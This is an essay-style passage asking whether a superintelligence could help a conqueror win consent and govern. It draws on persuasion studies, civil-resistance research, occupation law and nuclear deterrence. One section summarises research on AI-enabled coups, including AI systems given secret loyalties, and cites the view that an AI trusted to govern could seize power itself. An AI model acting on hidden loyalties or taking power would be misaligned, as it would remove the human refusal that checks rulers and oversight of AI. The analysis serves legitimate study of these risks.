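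German trust in the United States followed economic aid more than argument. It had been falling and recovered only after Washington announced large-scale aid, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion*. Later polling suggests the same. In 1951 the Allensbach polling institute asked West Germans when in the century their country had been best off. About 42 per cent chose the Nazi years before the war and two per cent chose the present. By 1963 some 60 per cent chose the present and ten per cent the Nazi years. Between those polls West Germany had grown rich, regained its sovereignty and brought up a new generation, so nobody can separate the effect of re-education from the effects of those changes.

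An AI tutor for every German in 1946 might have sped this up. It could have answered each person's excuses patiently and with evidence, an approach the conspiracy experiments suggest works. The Americans also had the facts about Nazi crimes on their side, whereas a conqueror who wanted permanent power would have a weaker case.

### Reaching people, and rivals who also have AI

Outside experiments, a persuader first has to get people to listen. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in two experiments with 10,417 Americans that AI chatbots were about as persuasive as video appeals by humans, including real campaign adverts. They then simulated the cost of reaching voters and estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots, against $100 for ordinary campaigning, but judged ordinary campaigning much easier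 to expand. Newer models do better once people are listening. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with 12,988 participants, begun in August 2025, in which every model beat the human appeal on immigration. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but reliable measurements of the results are lacking. Some voters may refuse to take part. In the surveys behind *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Americans and Britons found political outreach less acceptable if it used AI or set out to persuade, and said they would be more likely to avoid the campaign in future.

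A ruler who controls all the channels of communication has less trouble being heard. He can require people to talk with his AI system before they collect a ration card, though he cannot make them pay attention. He can also block competing sources, and people may not go looking for them. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free software for getting past China's internet censorship. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Some students were encouraged to read foreign news for a few months with quizzes and small rewards, and they kept reading it afterwards and became more critical of the government. Censorship seems to work partly because people do not know what they are missing, but a conquered population that had recently been free would know.

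The resistance, or a government in exile, may have persuasive AI of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test contests between persuasive AIs in their study of debaters and canvassers, but they suggested that such contests might shift power to the companies or states that build the systems and decide which positions they argue for. That would favour a conqueror with the only superintelligence. But the AI systems in the study's experiments won by producing many claims quickly, which much weaker systems can also do. The conqueror would have to search for computers to silence these weaker systems, as the Germans searched for radios.

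### Bostrom's propaganda campaign

The experiments offer some support for Bostrom's idea that propaganda could win over a great majority. In the 2026 study, 48 per cent of the people who opposed a policy before talking to an AI supported it afterwards. If 30 per cent of a country favoured a proposal and 48 per cent of the rest switched to supporting it, support would reach about 64 per cent, at least shortly after the conversations.

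Bostrom's campaign would also be easier than an occupier's in one respect. He imagined it promoting global unity before any conquest, so the audience would not be mourning people the speaker had killed. But the audience would still live under its own government, which could block the campaign, as the Soviet government blocked foreign news by seizing radios in 1941. Even if most people came to favour disarmament, a dictatorship could keep its weapons, because the officers who control them are chosen for loyalty.

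Even for a superintelligence, the method that works now probably has a limit, because people can read only so fast. Going from 12 checkable claims in a conversation to 37 added about four points. Tripling the number again might add another four, but the AI would then have to make a claim every seven or eight seconds for the whole 14 minutes. Much greater influence would have to come from something else. For example, people who had depended for years on an AI that always gave good advice about illnesses, debts and children might well take its political advice too. No experiment has lasted long enough to test this, and a conqueror would first have to spend those years giving people reasons to trust the AI.

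## Legitimacy and the refusal to obey

People who reject a conqueror's propaganda may still obey him out of fear or habit, or because he controls the food. But this kind of obedience is hard to maintain and can end suddenly. The ruler is in most danger when his own soldiers and officials stop obeying.

### Weber on why people obey

The German sociologist Max Weber, in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force in a territory. He thought that rule is most stable when people believe in the ruler's right to command, and he distinguished three grounds for this belief:

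- tradition, as when people obey a king because their ancestors obeyed his;
- charisma, meaning devotion to an exceptional person such as a prophet or war leader;
- legality, meaning belief in rules made by a recognised procedure and in officials appointed under them.

A foreign conqueror usually starts with none of these sources of legitimacy, though he can sometimes borrow them. In occupied Japan, MacArthur drew on tradition by keeping the emperor, and on legality by working through the parliament.

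In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber noted that people obey rulers out of self-interest, habit or helplessness as well as belief in their right to rule. If a ruler and his staff, the guards and officials who carry out his orders, share an interest in dominating subjects who cannot resist, the ruler may even stop claiming that right. But he still has to keep his staff loyal, and Weber thought that pay alone seldom does this for long. On this account, a ruler's survival depends more on his staff's beliefs than on those of his other subjects.

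### Arendt and Sharp on cooperation

In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an essay later expanded into the book *On Violence*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that political theorists had confused power with violence. By power she meant people's ability to act together, which depends on numbers. Violence depends on implements, and a few people with machine guns can use it against a multitude. Governments have always been far better armed than their subjects, but this superiority lasts only while soldiers and police follow orders. When they stop, the weapons can change hands, as happened within hours in the Hungarian revolution of 1956. She argued that even slave owners, whose slaves outnumbered them, had depended on solidarity with one another.

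Arendt accepted that refusal to obey can fail. She thought that if Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, the result would have been "massacre and submission". In her view, violence can destroy power but cannot create it, so a ruler who depends on terror eventually paralyses his own country. She considered foreign occupation the nearest thing to violence without power, which is why an invader looks at once for a local government to work through, like Vidkun Quisling's in German-occupied Norway.

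The American political scientist Gene Sharp drew practical advice from a similar theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers have no power of their own and depend on other people's labour, skills, money and obedience, all of which people can withhold. Sharp listed 198 ways of doing so, including strikes, boycotts and deliberate inefficiency. One of his best cases was in Norway, where Quisling ordered teachers in 1942 to join a new organisation that would serve Nazi aims in the schools. Most of the country's 12,000 teachers refused in writing. The authorities arrested about 1,000 of them and sent several hundred to forced labour in the Arctic, but the rest did not give in. Quisling abandoned the plan, though the German occupation lasted until the end of the war.

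### How often mass refusal succeeds

In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth tried to measure how well refusal works by comparing 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of these campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. Chenoweth extended the data to 2019 in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020).

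| Period | Campaigns | Successful nonviolent campaigns | Successful violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 323 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 565 that had ended | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | not given | under 34% | 8% |

Stephan and Chenoweth explained the difference mainly by participation. More people will join a strike than a guerrilla band, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to include friends and relatives of people who work for the government. Among campaigns that the government met with violence, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. Such defections occurred in 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones, but in a regression, nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on defections. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale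 defections, presumably because officials, workers or business owners withdrew their support, or because the government feared a mutiny.

The decline since 2010 coincided with smaller movements. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s, but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth also blamed movements for relying too much on marches and too little on strikes, and noted that governments had learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. The decline began before capable AI existed, so it is not evidence of how AI affects resistance.

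Other researchers doubt the headline comparison. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) re-ran the analysis in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011), which uses the same data. In three of the book's eight statistical models, the effect of nonviolence was not significant on its own, although the printed table marked it as significant. The models Dworschak examined most closely control for the number of participants, which may hide part of the effect, since attracting participants is how nonviolence is supposed to work. His other objection, that the data may leave out failed nonviolent campaigns, is harder to answer. Historians record a failed rebellion that killed thousands, but may never hear of a peaceful movement that the police broke up in its first month. In his simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn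 the main finding.

Crabtree and Holbein's *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026) likewise concluded that the data do not support a strong general advantage for nonviolence, though it found no evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. According to Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, they also published a working paper in August, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

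The argument about AI needs only the weaker claim that refusal sometimes brings down a government even when the government has overwhelming force, and individual cases establish this. In the Philippines in 1986, Ferdinand Marcos claimed to have won an election that observers thought he had lost. People went on strike and withdrew their savings from state-controlled banks, part of the army mutinied, and unarmed civilians surrounded the rebels' barracks to protect them. Marcos still had most of his tanks when he fled.

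### Campaigns against foreign occupiers

A foreign occupier's soldiers have fewer friends and relatives in the crowd. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that this could weaken resistance, citing the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung's idea that resisters have less leverage over opponents who differ from them in language, religion and culture.

*The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of Chenoweth and Stephan's book, reports that nonviolent campaigns against occupation had only a slight advantage over violent ones. Even this advantage is hard to interpret, because Griffiths and Wasser found in *Does Violent Secessionism Work?* that only 33 of the 75 "anti-occupation" campaigns opposed a foreign military occupier. The other 42 opposed a power with some legal claim to the territory, usually a colonial one. Many of the 33 were resistance movements against Nazi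 Germany, which other armies defeated, so the Greek resistance does not count as a full success in the data, although the Germans left.

East Timor, which Griffiths and Wasser put in the colonial group, is the most encouraging case. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its campaign had largely destroyed the armed resistance and killed nearly a third of the population. From 1988 a network of activists organised peaceful protests. In November 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 protesters in Dili, and a British cameraman filmed the killings. Foreign pressure grew, and in 1998 an economic crisis and mass protests brought down President Suharto. Almost 80 per cent of East Timorese voted for independence the next year. The resistance depended on foreign governments that could embarrass Indonesia and on Indonesians who could overthrow their own ruler.

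International rules also mattered to colonies. In 1960 the United Nations declared that colonial peoples had a right to independence. Griffiths and Wasser counted 58 independence movements in overseas territories that qualified under the new rules. All succeeded, 53 of them without significant violence. Movements in territories adjoining the rest of the state succeeded much less often, in 22 per cent of nonviolent cases and 14 per cent of violent ones. Whether a movement used violence therefore seems to have mattered less than whether other states accepted its claim. If one state dominated the whole world, there would be no outside governments whose opinion could help resisters.

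*Resistance is not futile* (2026) found that campaigns made up only of ethnic groups excluded from power succeed less often than those of privileged groups, but that excluded groups still do better without violence than with it.

Bahrain in 2011 shows how foreign soldiers can help a ruler. On some days more than 100,000 people marched in a country with about 570,000 citizens. The monarchy had recruited many of its police from Pakistan, Yemen and other countries, and in March more than 1,000 Saudi soldiers arrived to guard key sites while Bahraini forces cleared the streets. There was no large-scale mutiny, and the uprising failed. Foreign police and soldiers can still tire or sympathise with protesters, but those in Bahrain did not have to worry about meeting their neighbours in the crowd.

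### Armies and offices without people

Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could end a ruler's dependence on supporters, because they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. She also quoted a prediction, still unfulfilled more than half a century later, that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years".

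Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out how this could happen in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report on how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They started from the observation that even dictators now need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to produce. They described three ways in which AI could remove this check:

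- leaders could replace people with AI systems built to be loyal to them personally;
- someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden until those systems were running the army;
- a few people could have exclusive access to AI that plans, designs weapons and hacks better than any human expert.

In March 1920 a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, seized Berlin with a brigade of mutinous troops. The regular army would not fire on them, and the elected government fled. But senior civil servants would not take Kapp's orders, the central bank would not release money to him, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off electricity and water. He gave up after four days. If AI systems loyal to Kapp had run the ministries, the payments and the power stations, the refusals of officials and workers would not have helped his opponents.

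Davidson and his co-authors were writing about a country's own government, but a foreign occupier depends on people in the same roles, and also on its own soldiers' willingness to stay abroad. This limited the United States even during the atomic monopoly. In January 1946, thousands of American soldiers marched in Manila to demand that the Army send them home faster, and others protested in Germany, France and Hawaii. The Army had more than eight million soldiers at the end of the war in Europe and fewer than two million by the middle of 1946. Most of this reduction was already planned, but the protests made it politically harder to slow down. An occupier that used robots instead of soldiers would not face protests like these.

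Arendt thought that ruling others by violence eventually damages a country's own government, and cited the fear in imperial Britain that the English would become the last "subject race". An army of machines would make it easier for a government to subject its own people, because it could use the army at home as well as abroad.

### Losing influence without a coup

People can lose this leverage without a conspiracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot work without people. Olson's ruler, who protects the people he taxes, is one example, and a firm that has to offer its staff acceptable terms is another. If AI takes over more of the work, these incentives weaken. The changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI than from workers can lobby for laws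 that suit AI, and those laws speed up the replacement of workers.

States that live on oil give some evidence about this. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that, other things being equal, countries that depend more on oil exports are less democratic. One explanation is that their rulers can spend without taxing, so they have less need to bargain with taxpayers. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that existing institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens. A conquered country would have no such institutions to restrain the conqueror.

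### Leverage during the transition

Machines would not replace everyone at once. Until they did, the people still in essential jobs could stop the whole system, however few they were. If ten technicians maintain the robots that run a port, and nobody else can do it, the port closes when they strike. They lose this power when the owner finds replacements, even imperfect ones. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, thinking themselves indispensable. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work kept about half the flights running at first.

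People who foresee this could use their leverage early, for example to demand laws on who may command AI systems or to refuse to build an army that answers to one person. But each step of automation may seem too small to justify a strike, and the workers replaced first will already have lost their leverage when the last ones want their help. A government or company can also pay the few remaining technicians very well, which would give them the common interest with the ruler that Weber described.

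*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. But unemployed voters, strikes and sabotage could slow the construction of data centres and power stations. These pressures might be stronger under occupation, though people would have no vote and would face worse punishment.

AI systems might also be able to refuse. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic noted that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate, and said it wanted Claude to refuse to cooperate, as those people might have done. This would help only if the ruler had to use a model trained this way. A state that built its own model could choose not to train it to refuse. A model trained to follow its country's law might also help govern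 a conquered people if that law permitted it.

A ruler who does without human supporters also loses a check on the AI, since soldiers who might refuse his orders could refuse the AI's too. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who seizes power through AI has to trust it to do the work and cannot easily use people to control it, which makes it much easier for the AI to take power itself.

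### Whether good government earns consent

If a superintelligence governed well, people might come to accept it. In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset distinguished legitimacy from effectiveness, and argued that a government that performs well for long enough can become legitimate. Evidence from China seems to support him. In *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020), Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jesse Turiel reported that satisfaction with the central government rose from 86 to 93 per cent between 2003 and 2016, a period of very fast economic growth, in surveys of more than 31,000 people.

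People may not answer such questions honestly, so Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used a method that hides individual answers. They gave some people a list of harmless statements and others the same list plus a statement supporting the government, and asked only how many statements each person agreed with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the added statement. Support for the Communist Party was between 50 and 70 per cent by this method, compared with more than 90 per cent when they asked directly. That is still a majority, but these people were judging a government of their own nationality.

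Foreigners get less credit than locals for the same performance. Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 men in Pashtun areas of Afghanistan in 2011. Harm by the NATO-led force reduced men's support for it and increased their support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the NATO-led force. In Iraq, Gallup interviewed about 3,400 people in the spring of 2004. Of these, 61 per cent thought that removing Saddam Hussein had been worth the hardship, but 71 per cent regarded the coalition troops mainly as occupiers, and 57 per cent wanted them to leave immediately. The coalition had failed to provide security or reliable electricity, so these results do not show how Iraqis would have judged a competent occupier.

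American rule in the Philippines before the Second World War comes closer to that case, because the Americans built schools and improved public health. Even so, the Filipino leader Manuel Quezon said he preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. Quezon stood to gain from independence, as the man most likely to lead the new country, but Filipino voters also kept electing parties that demanded it.

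Some people do choose a distant ruler. In 1974 France held a referendum on independence in the Comoro Islands, off East Africa. The other islands voted for it almost unanimously, but nearly two-thirds of voters on Mayotte chose to stay French, and Mayotte is now a French department. Its people had old rivalries with the neighbouring islands, and France offered them citizenship, representation in parliament and eventually a much higher income. A conqueror could make a similar offer, but full citizenship would give the conquered people a share in governing the conqueror's own country. If they were the larger population, they would outnumber its original citizens.

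Fair treatment may matter as much to legitimacy as good results. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He found that their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they felt the police and courts had treated them fairly, including by listening to them, than on whether they had won their case. A patient AI official that explained every decision might do well by this standard, but it would do less well if people knew that nothing they told it could change the policy.

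### Self-determination and the law of occupation

Under international law, competence does not give anyone the right to rule. The UN's 1960 declaration on colonies stated that a people's lack of political, economic or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence.

The law of occupation assumes that foreign rule is temporary. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 requires an occupier to restore public order and safety as far as possible while respecting the country's existing laws "unless absolutely prevented". The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 adds protections for the inhabitants, several of which bear on rule through AI:

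- Under Article 47, the occupier cannot remove people's protection by annexing the territory or changing its government.
- Article 51 bans the occupier from forcing inhabitants into its armed forces, and from using pressure or propaganda to get them to volunteer.
- Article 54 bans punishing officials and judges who stop work for reasons of conscience, though the occupier may remove them from their posts.
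- Article 55 obliges the occupier to ensure food and medical supplies as far as its means allow.

Article 54 protects the kind of refusal that Sharp recommended. Its drafters could assume that an occupier who dismissed every official would struggle to govern. An occupier with AI clerks could lawfully dismiss them all and keep governing. Under Articles 43 and 55, a superintelligence would have to do more than an ordinary army to feed people and keep order, because it would be able to do more. But that ability would not justify redesigning the country.

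Occupiers have stretched or ignored these rules. In Germany the Allies did not consider themselves bound to preserve Nazi law. In March 2003 the British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, warned that major economic reforms in Iraq would be unlawful without the authority of the UN Security Council. That September the occupation authority opened most of the economy to foreign ownership, relying on a broadly worded Council resolution. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territories was unlawful, but Israel stayed. The rules depend on enforcement by other states and by the occupying state's own courts and voters. A state that no outsider could resist would obey them only if its own institutions forced it to.

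### Ruling with AI and rule by AI

People governed by a foreign state through AI still know which state rules them and whom to blame, and nationalism works against that state much as it would against a human administration. They can also appeal to the state's citizens and judges, as the East Timorese appealed to Indonesians.

An AI system that ruled in its own name would belong to no nation, which might make it easier to accept. Italian cities in the Middle Ages hired a *podestà*, a chief magistrate from another city, because local factions trusted an outsider more than each other. But the cities chose him, usually for a year or less, and many held back part of his pay until they had examined his conduct. Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it potentially the most tyrannical form of government, since nobody is left to answer for what it does. An AI ruler that its subjects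 could not question or dismiss would fit her description.

Surveys suggest that many people are open to some rule by AI. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 Europeans in 11 countries whether they would give some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. About 51 per cent were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain, but 69 per cent of Britons were against. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60 per cent of Americans opposed it. The answers may partly reflect dislike of politicians.

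People were more cautious when they compared specific arrangements. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 Germans to judge ways of deciding the European Union's budget. Respondents rated decisions by an AI system alone as the least legitimate. When AI made a proposal and politicians decided, they thought the process and its results were about as legitimate as when politicians acted without AI, but they considered this arrangement less democratic.

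These questions were hypothetical, and the people answering them already had a government of their own. Respondents who would give an algorithm a seat in parliament were presumably imagining one that their country had chosen and could remove. Their answers are weak evidence of whether they would accept one brought in by a foreign army.

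## Nuclear-armed rivals and influence without conquest

A foreign army can install an AI ruler only in a country it can invade. In 1945 the United States had no reason to fear atomic retaliation, but nine states now have nuclear weapons, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). A superintelligence might make a conqueror much better at governing than the Americans were in 1945, but he would first have to disarm rivals who could destroy his cities.

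### The second strike

A second strike is a state's nuclear retaliation after an attack. If a state can count on delivering one, nobody gains by attacking it first. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles on lorries that move around the country.

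In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon compared war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He said a crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids the risk of nuclear war it is willing to run, and a weak state that cares more can outbid a strong one. North Korea has about seven per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, but no stronger state can safely invade it. A country that outgrew the rest of the world would face the same problem with any nuclear-armed state that refused to obey it.

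Most countries have no nuclear weapons to deter a conqueror. The nine nuclear states are home to a little under half of the world's people, and some other countries can rely on a nuclear ally's promise to defend them. The rest would have to resist by other means.

### Three ways AI might threaten it

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed nuclear deterrence in March 2026 with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast. They described three ways to prevent a rival's second strike: destroy all its weapons at once, stop its leaders from ordering a launch, or shoot down whatever it launches.

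Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines in a large and noisy ocean. AI might pick out a submarine by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but the defender could jam the sensors or broadcast recorded submarine noise as a decoy. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it could never have destroyed them all at once. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The retired American general John Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if a rival's AI could reliably locate a country's submerged missile submarines, that country might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate.

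AI makes missiles on lorries easier to find, because it can search satellite images much faster than human analysts. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones at night or under cloud. These measures are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

Winter-Levy thought cyberattack was the most plausible way for AI to matter, and the hardest to assess. An attacker might delay a rival's orders while other weapons searched for the rival's missiles. But nuclear states use several separate networks, and some of their bunkers lie 700 metres underground. An attacker also cannot test its software on the real network without risking discovery. Even if the attack cut off a country's leaders, the country might still retaliate. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed Britain, and the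 Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger a launch if its leaders were dead.

A missile shield would have about half an hour to find and destroy hundreds of warheads among decoys that cost much less than the interceptors. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would pass underneath any such shield.

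### How sure an attacker would have to be

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a mathematical model of the race to build advanced AI, includes a formula for the decision to attack a nuclear state first. Let π be the probability that the attack prevents all retaliation, V the value of the resulting dominance, D the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, and I the cost of attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the point at which attacking is just worthwhile as

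πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so the prize has to be worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose the defender has 300 weapons, each with the same independent chance of surviving the attack and getting past any missile shield. Suppose also that the attack causes a loss of 1 unit and retaliation a loss of 100.

| Chance that each weapon gets through | Chance that none does | Smallest prize worth attacking for |
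|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | about 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | about 36 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | about 4 |

An attack that stops 99 per cent of the weapons would therefore be a terrible gamble. The units are invented, but the attack would have to be nearly perfect whatever units were used. Real failures would also not be independent, because one mistake, such as missing a hidden base, could leave dozens of weapons intact. The attacker could not discover such a mistake by rehearsing.

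This is why Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any state could be confident enough to attack. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system's claim to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and launch hundreds or thousands of warheads on that basis. Fearon similarly argued that thousands of untested steps would have to go right, so he could not see how even a very capable AI system could estimate the chance of success. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher cited in both arguments, thinks the necessary calculations may be impossible for any computer, though Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far.

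The table treats any retaliation as equally bad. Some strategists disagree, and American policy has long reflected their view. Losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, so an attack that destroyed most of a rival's weapons might have some value even if it missed a few. On this view, a state with better AI might take greater risks in a crisis because it would expect to suffer less if war broke out.

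Governing capacity affects V, the value of victory in the formula. In 1949 V was low, because a defeated Soviet Union would have been a ruin that the Americans could not govern. V would be higher for conquerors who could govern a country and use its economy. If it rose from 10 units to 50, attacking would benefit them at 74 per cent confidence, whereas before they would have needed more than 90 per cent. In the first row, no plausible prize would justify attacking. Governing capacity therefore adds to the danger mainly after AI has made a disarming attack much more likely to work.

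Fearon made one exception to his scepticism, for an AI system that could control the minds of chosen individuals. An attacker might use it to control the people who guard and launch the weapons. So far, there is little evidence of this ability from persuasion experiments.

### The case that an AI lead could disarm a rival

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing view more specific with an argument about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, building more interceptors would make sense. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford enough satellites, undersea drones and interceptors to threaten all of a rival's weapons, while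 the rival still paid the old prices for new weapons.

Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold reduction is weaker than the rest of his argument. He examined the accounts of two rocket companies, which spent between about half and 70 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the reduction would have to come from production, where he also expects savings because the price of many parts mostly reflects design and testing.

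Pimpale also estimates that accurate, low-yield weapons could keep the deaths from such an attack to tens of thousands. If he is right, Eisenhower's objection about the bodies in the streets would be much weaker. But this estimate is for a successful attack, and a leader would also have to consider how many people would die if it failed. Pimpale thinks the leading state would gain great bargaining power even if it never fired. The United States won few Soviet concessions during its atomic monopoly, though it made few specific threats.

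The dispute depends partly on how fast a threatened state can respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American warheads usually take a decade, and that the first of a new class of missile submarines, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031. Netting and decoys take much less time. A huge programme of satellites and interceptors would be visible for years, giving rivals time to build more weapons. Rivals might get no warning of software that extracted more from intelligence the leader already had, and Winter-Levy thought such software was more likely to create sudden, temporary openings.

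Rivals might respond in ways that endanger everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Modern War Institute article notes that North Korea said in 2022 it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Many governments have promised to keep a human in the loop, but they have not agreed on what that means or how to enforce it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

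### Sabotage before anyone wins

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the possibility of a decisive breakthrough seriously and distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue opponents by means such as an overwhelming cyberattack, but other nuclear states could still retaliate. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also have overcome their nuclear deterrent and could do what it liked with them.

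Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before anyone reaches the second level. A state that saw a rival approaching a monopoly would fear for its survival whether the rival kept control of its AI or lost it. It could spy on the project, corrupt its data, attack the power supply of its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres themselves. They call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear which projects would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

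If they are right, no state will get the chance to govern the world with a superintelligence, because its rivals will sabotage the project first. But the rivals would have to know when to act. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials still doubted that the American monopoly was over. According to the Modern War Institute article, there would be no comparable signal when somebody builds a superintelligence. Without one, a rival might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late.

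The record of preventive attacks also counts against their theory. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and American aircraft struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but none of the countries attacked had the bomb. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, and no state has since tried to destroy the strategic programme of a nuclear power. A government that can threaten retaliation for an attack on its cities may be able to protect its data centres with the same threat.

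The other contributors to the RAND collection mostly worried about what leaders would believe. Karl Mueller observed that fear of a disarming attack could push a state into preventive war even if the attack was technically impossible. Miles Brundage thought a state that believed its deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first, and he blamed the speed of the race for this danger. Sarah Kreps argued almost the opposite, that a long period in which nobody knew how far the others had got would be the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it.

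*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) argues that whether deterrence survives matters more than who wins the AI race. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, and if it fails, everyone is in danger. But deterrence would only prevent the winner from ruling nuclear-armed states by force. A leading power might still get much of what it wants from other countries without invading them.

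### Empire by invitation

The United States gained influence in Western Europe without conquest during its atomic monopoly. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad, in *Empire by Invitation?* (1986), argued that American power expanded more than Soviet power after the Second World War, and that West European governments mostly asked for it. When the United States offered aid in June 1947, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, quickly helped to organise the European response. In early 1948 he pressed Washington to back a West European defence pact, and that March Norway, fearing Soviet demands, asked Britain and the United States what help it could expect. The North Atlantic Treaty followed in April 1949.

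Lundestad thought that the Americans accepted the invitations for their own reasons, above all fear of the Soviet Union. They gained real power by doing so. The Marshall Plan provided about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952. A government that received grants had to set aside an equal sum in its own currency and agree with American officials on how to spend it, which gave the Americans a say in its budget. In 1956, when Britain and France invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal, the United States refused to help support the pound until the British agreed to withdraw.

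There were limits to what the United States could demand of its allies. The Americans wanted Britain to join a more united Western Europe, but Britain stayed out of the coal and steel community that France and West Germany founded. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, which they did. By contrast, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia two years later because the Czechoslovak communist government had relaxed censorship.

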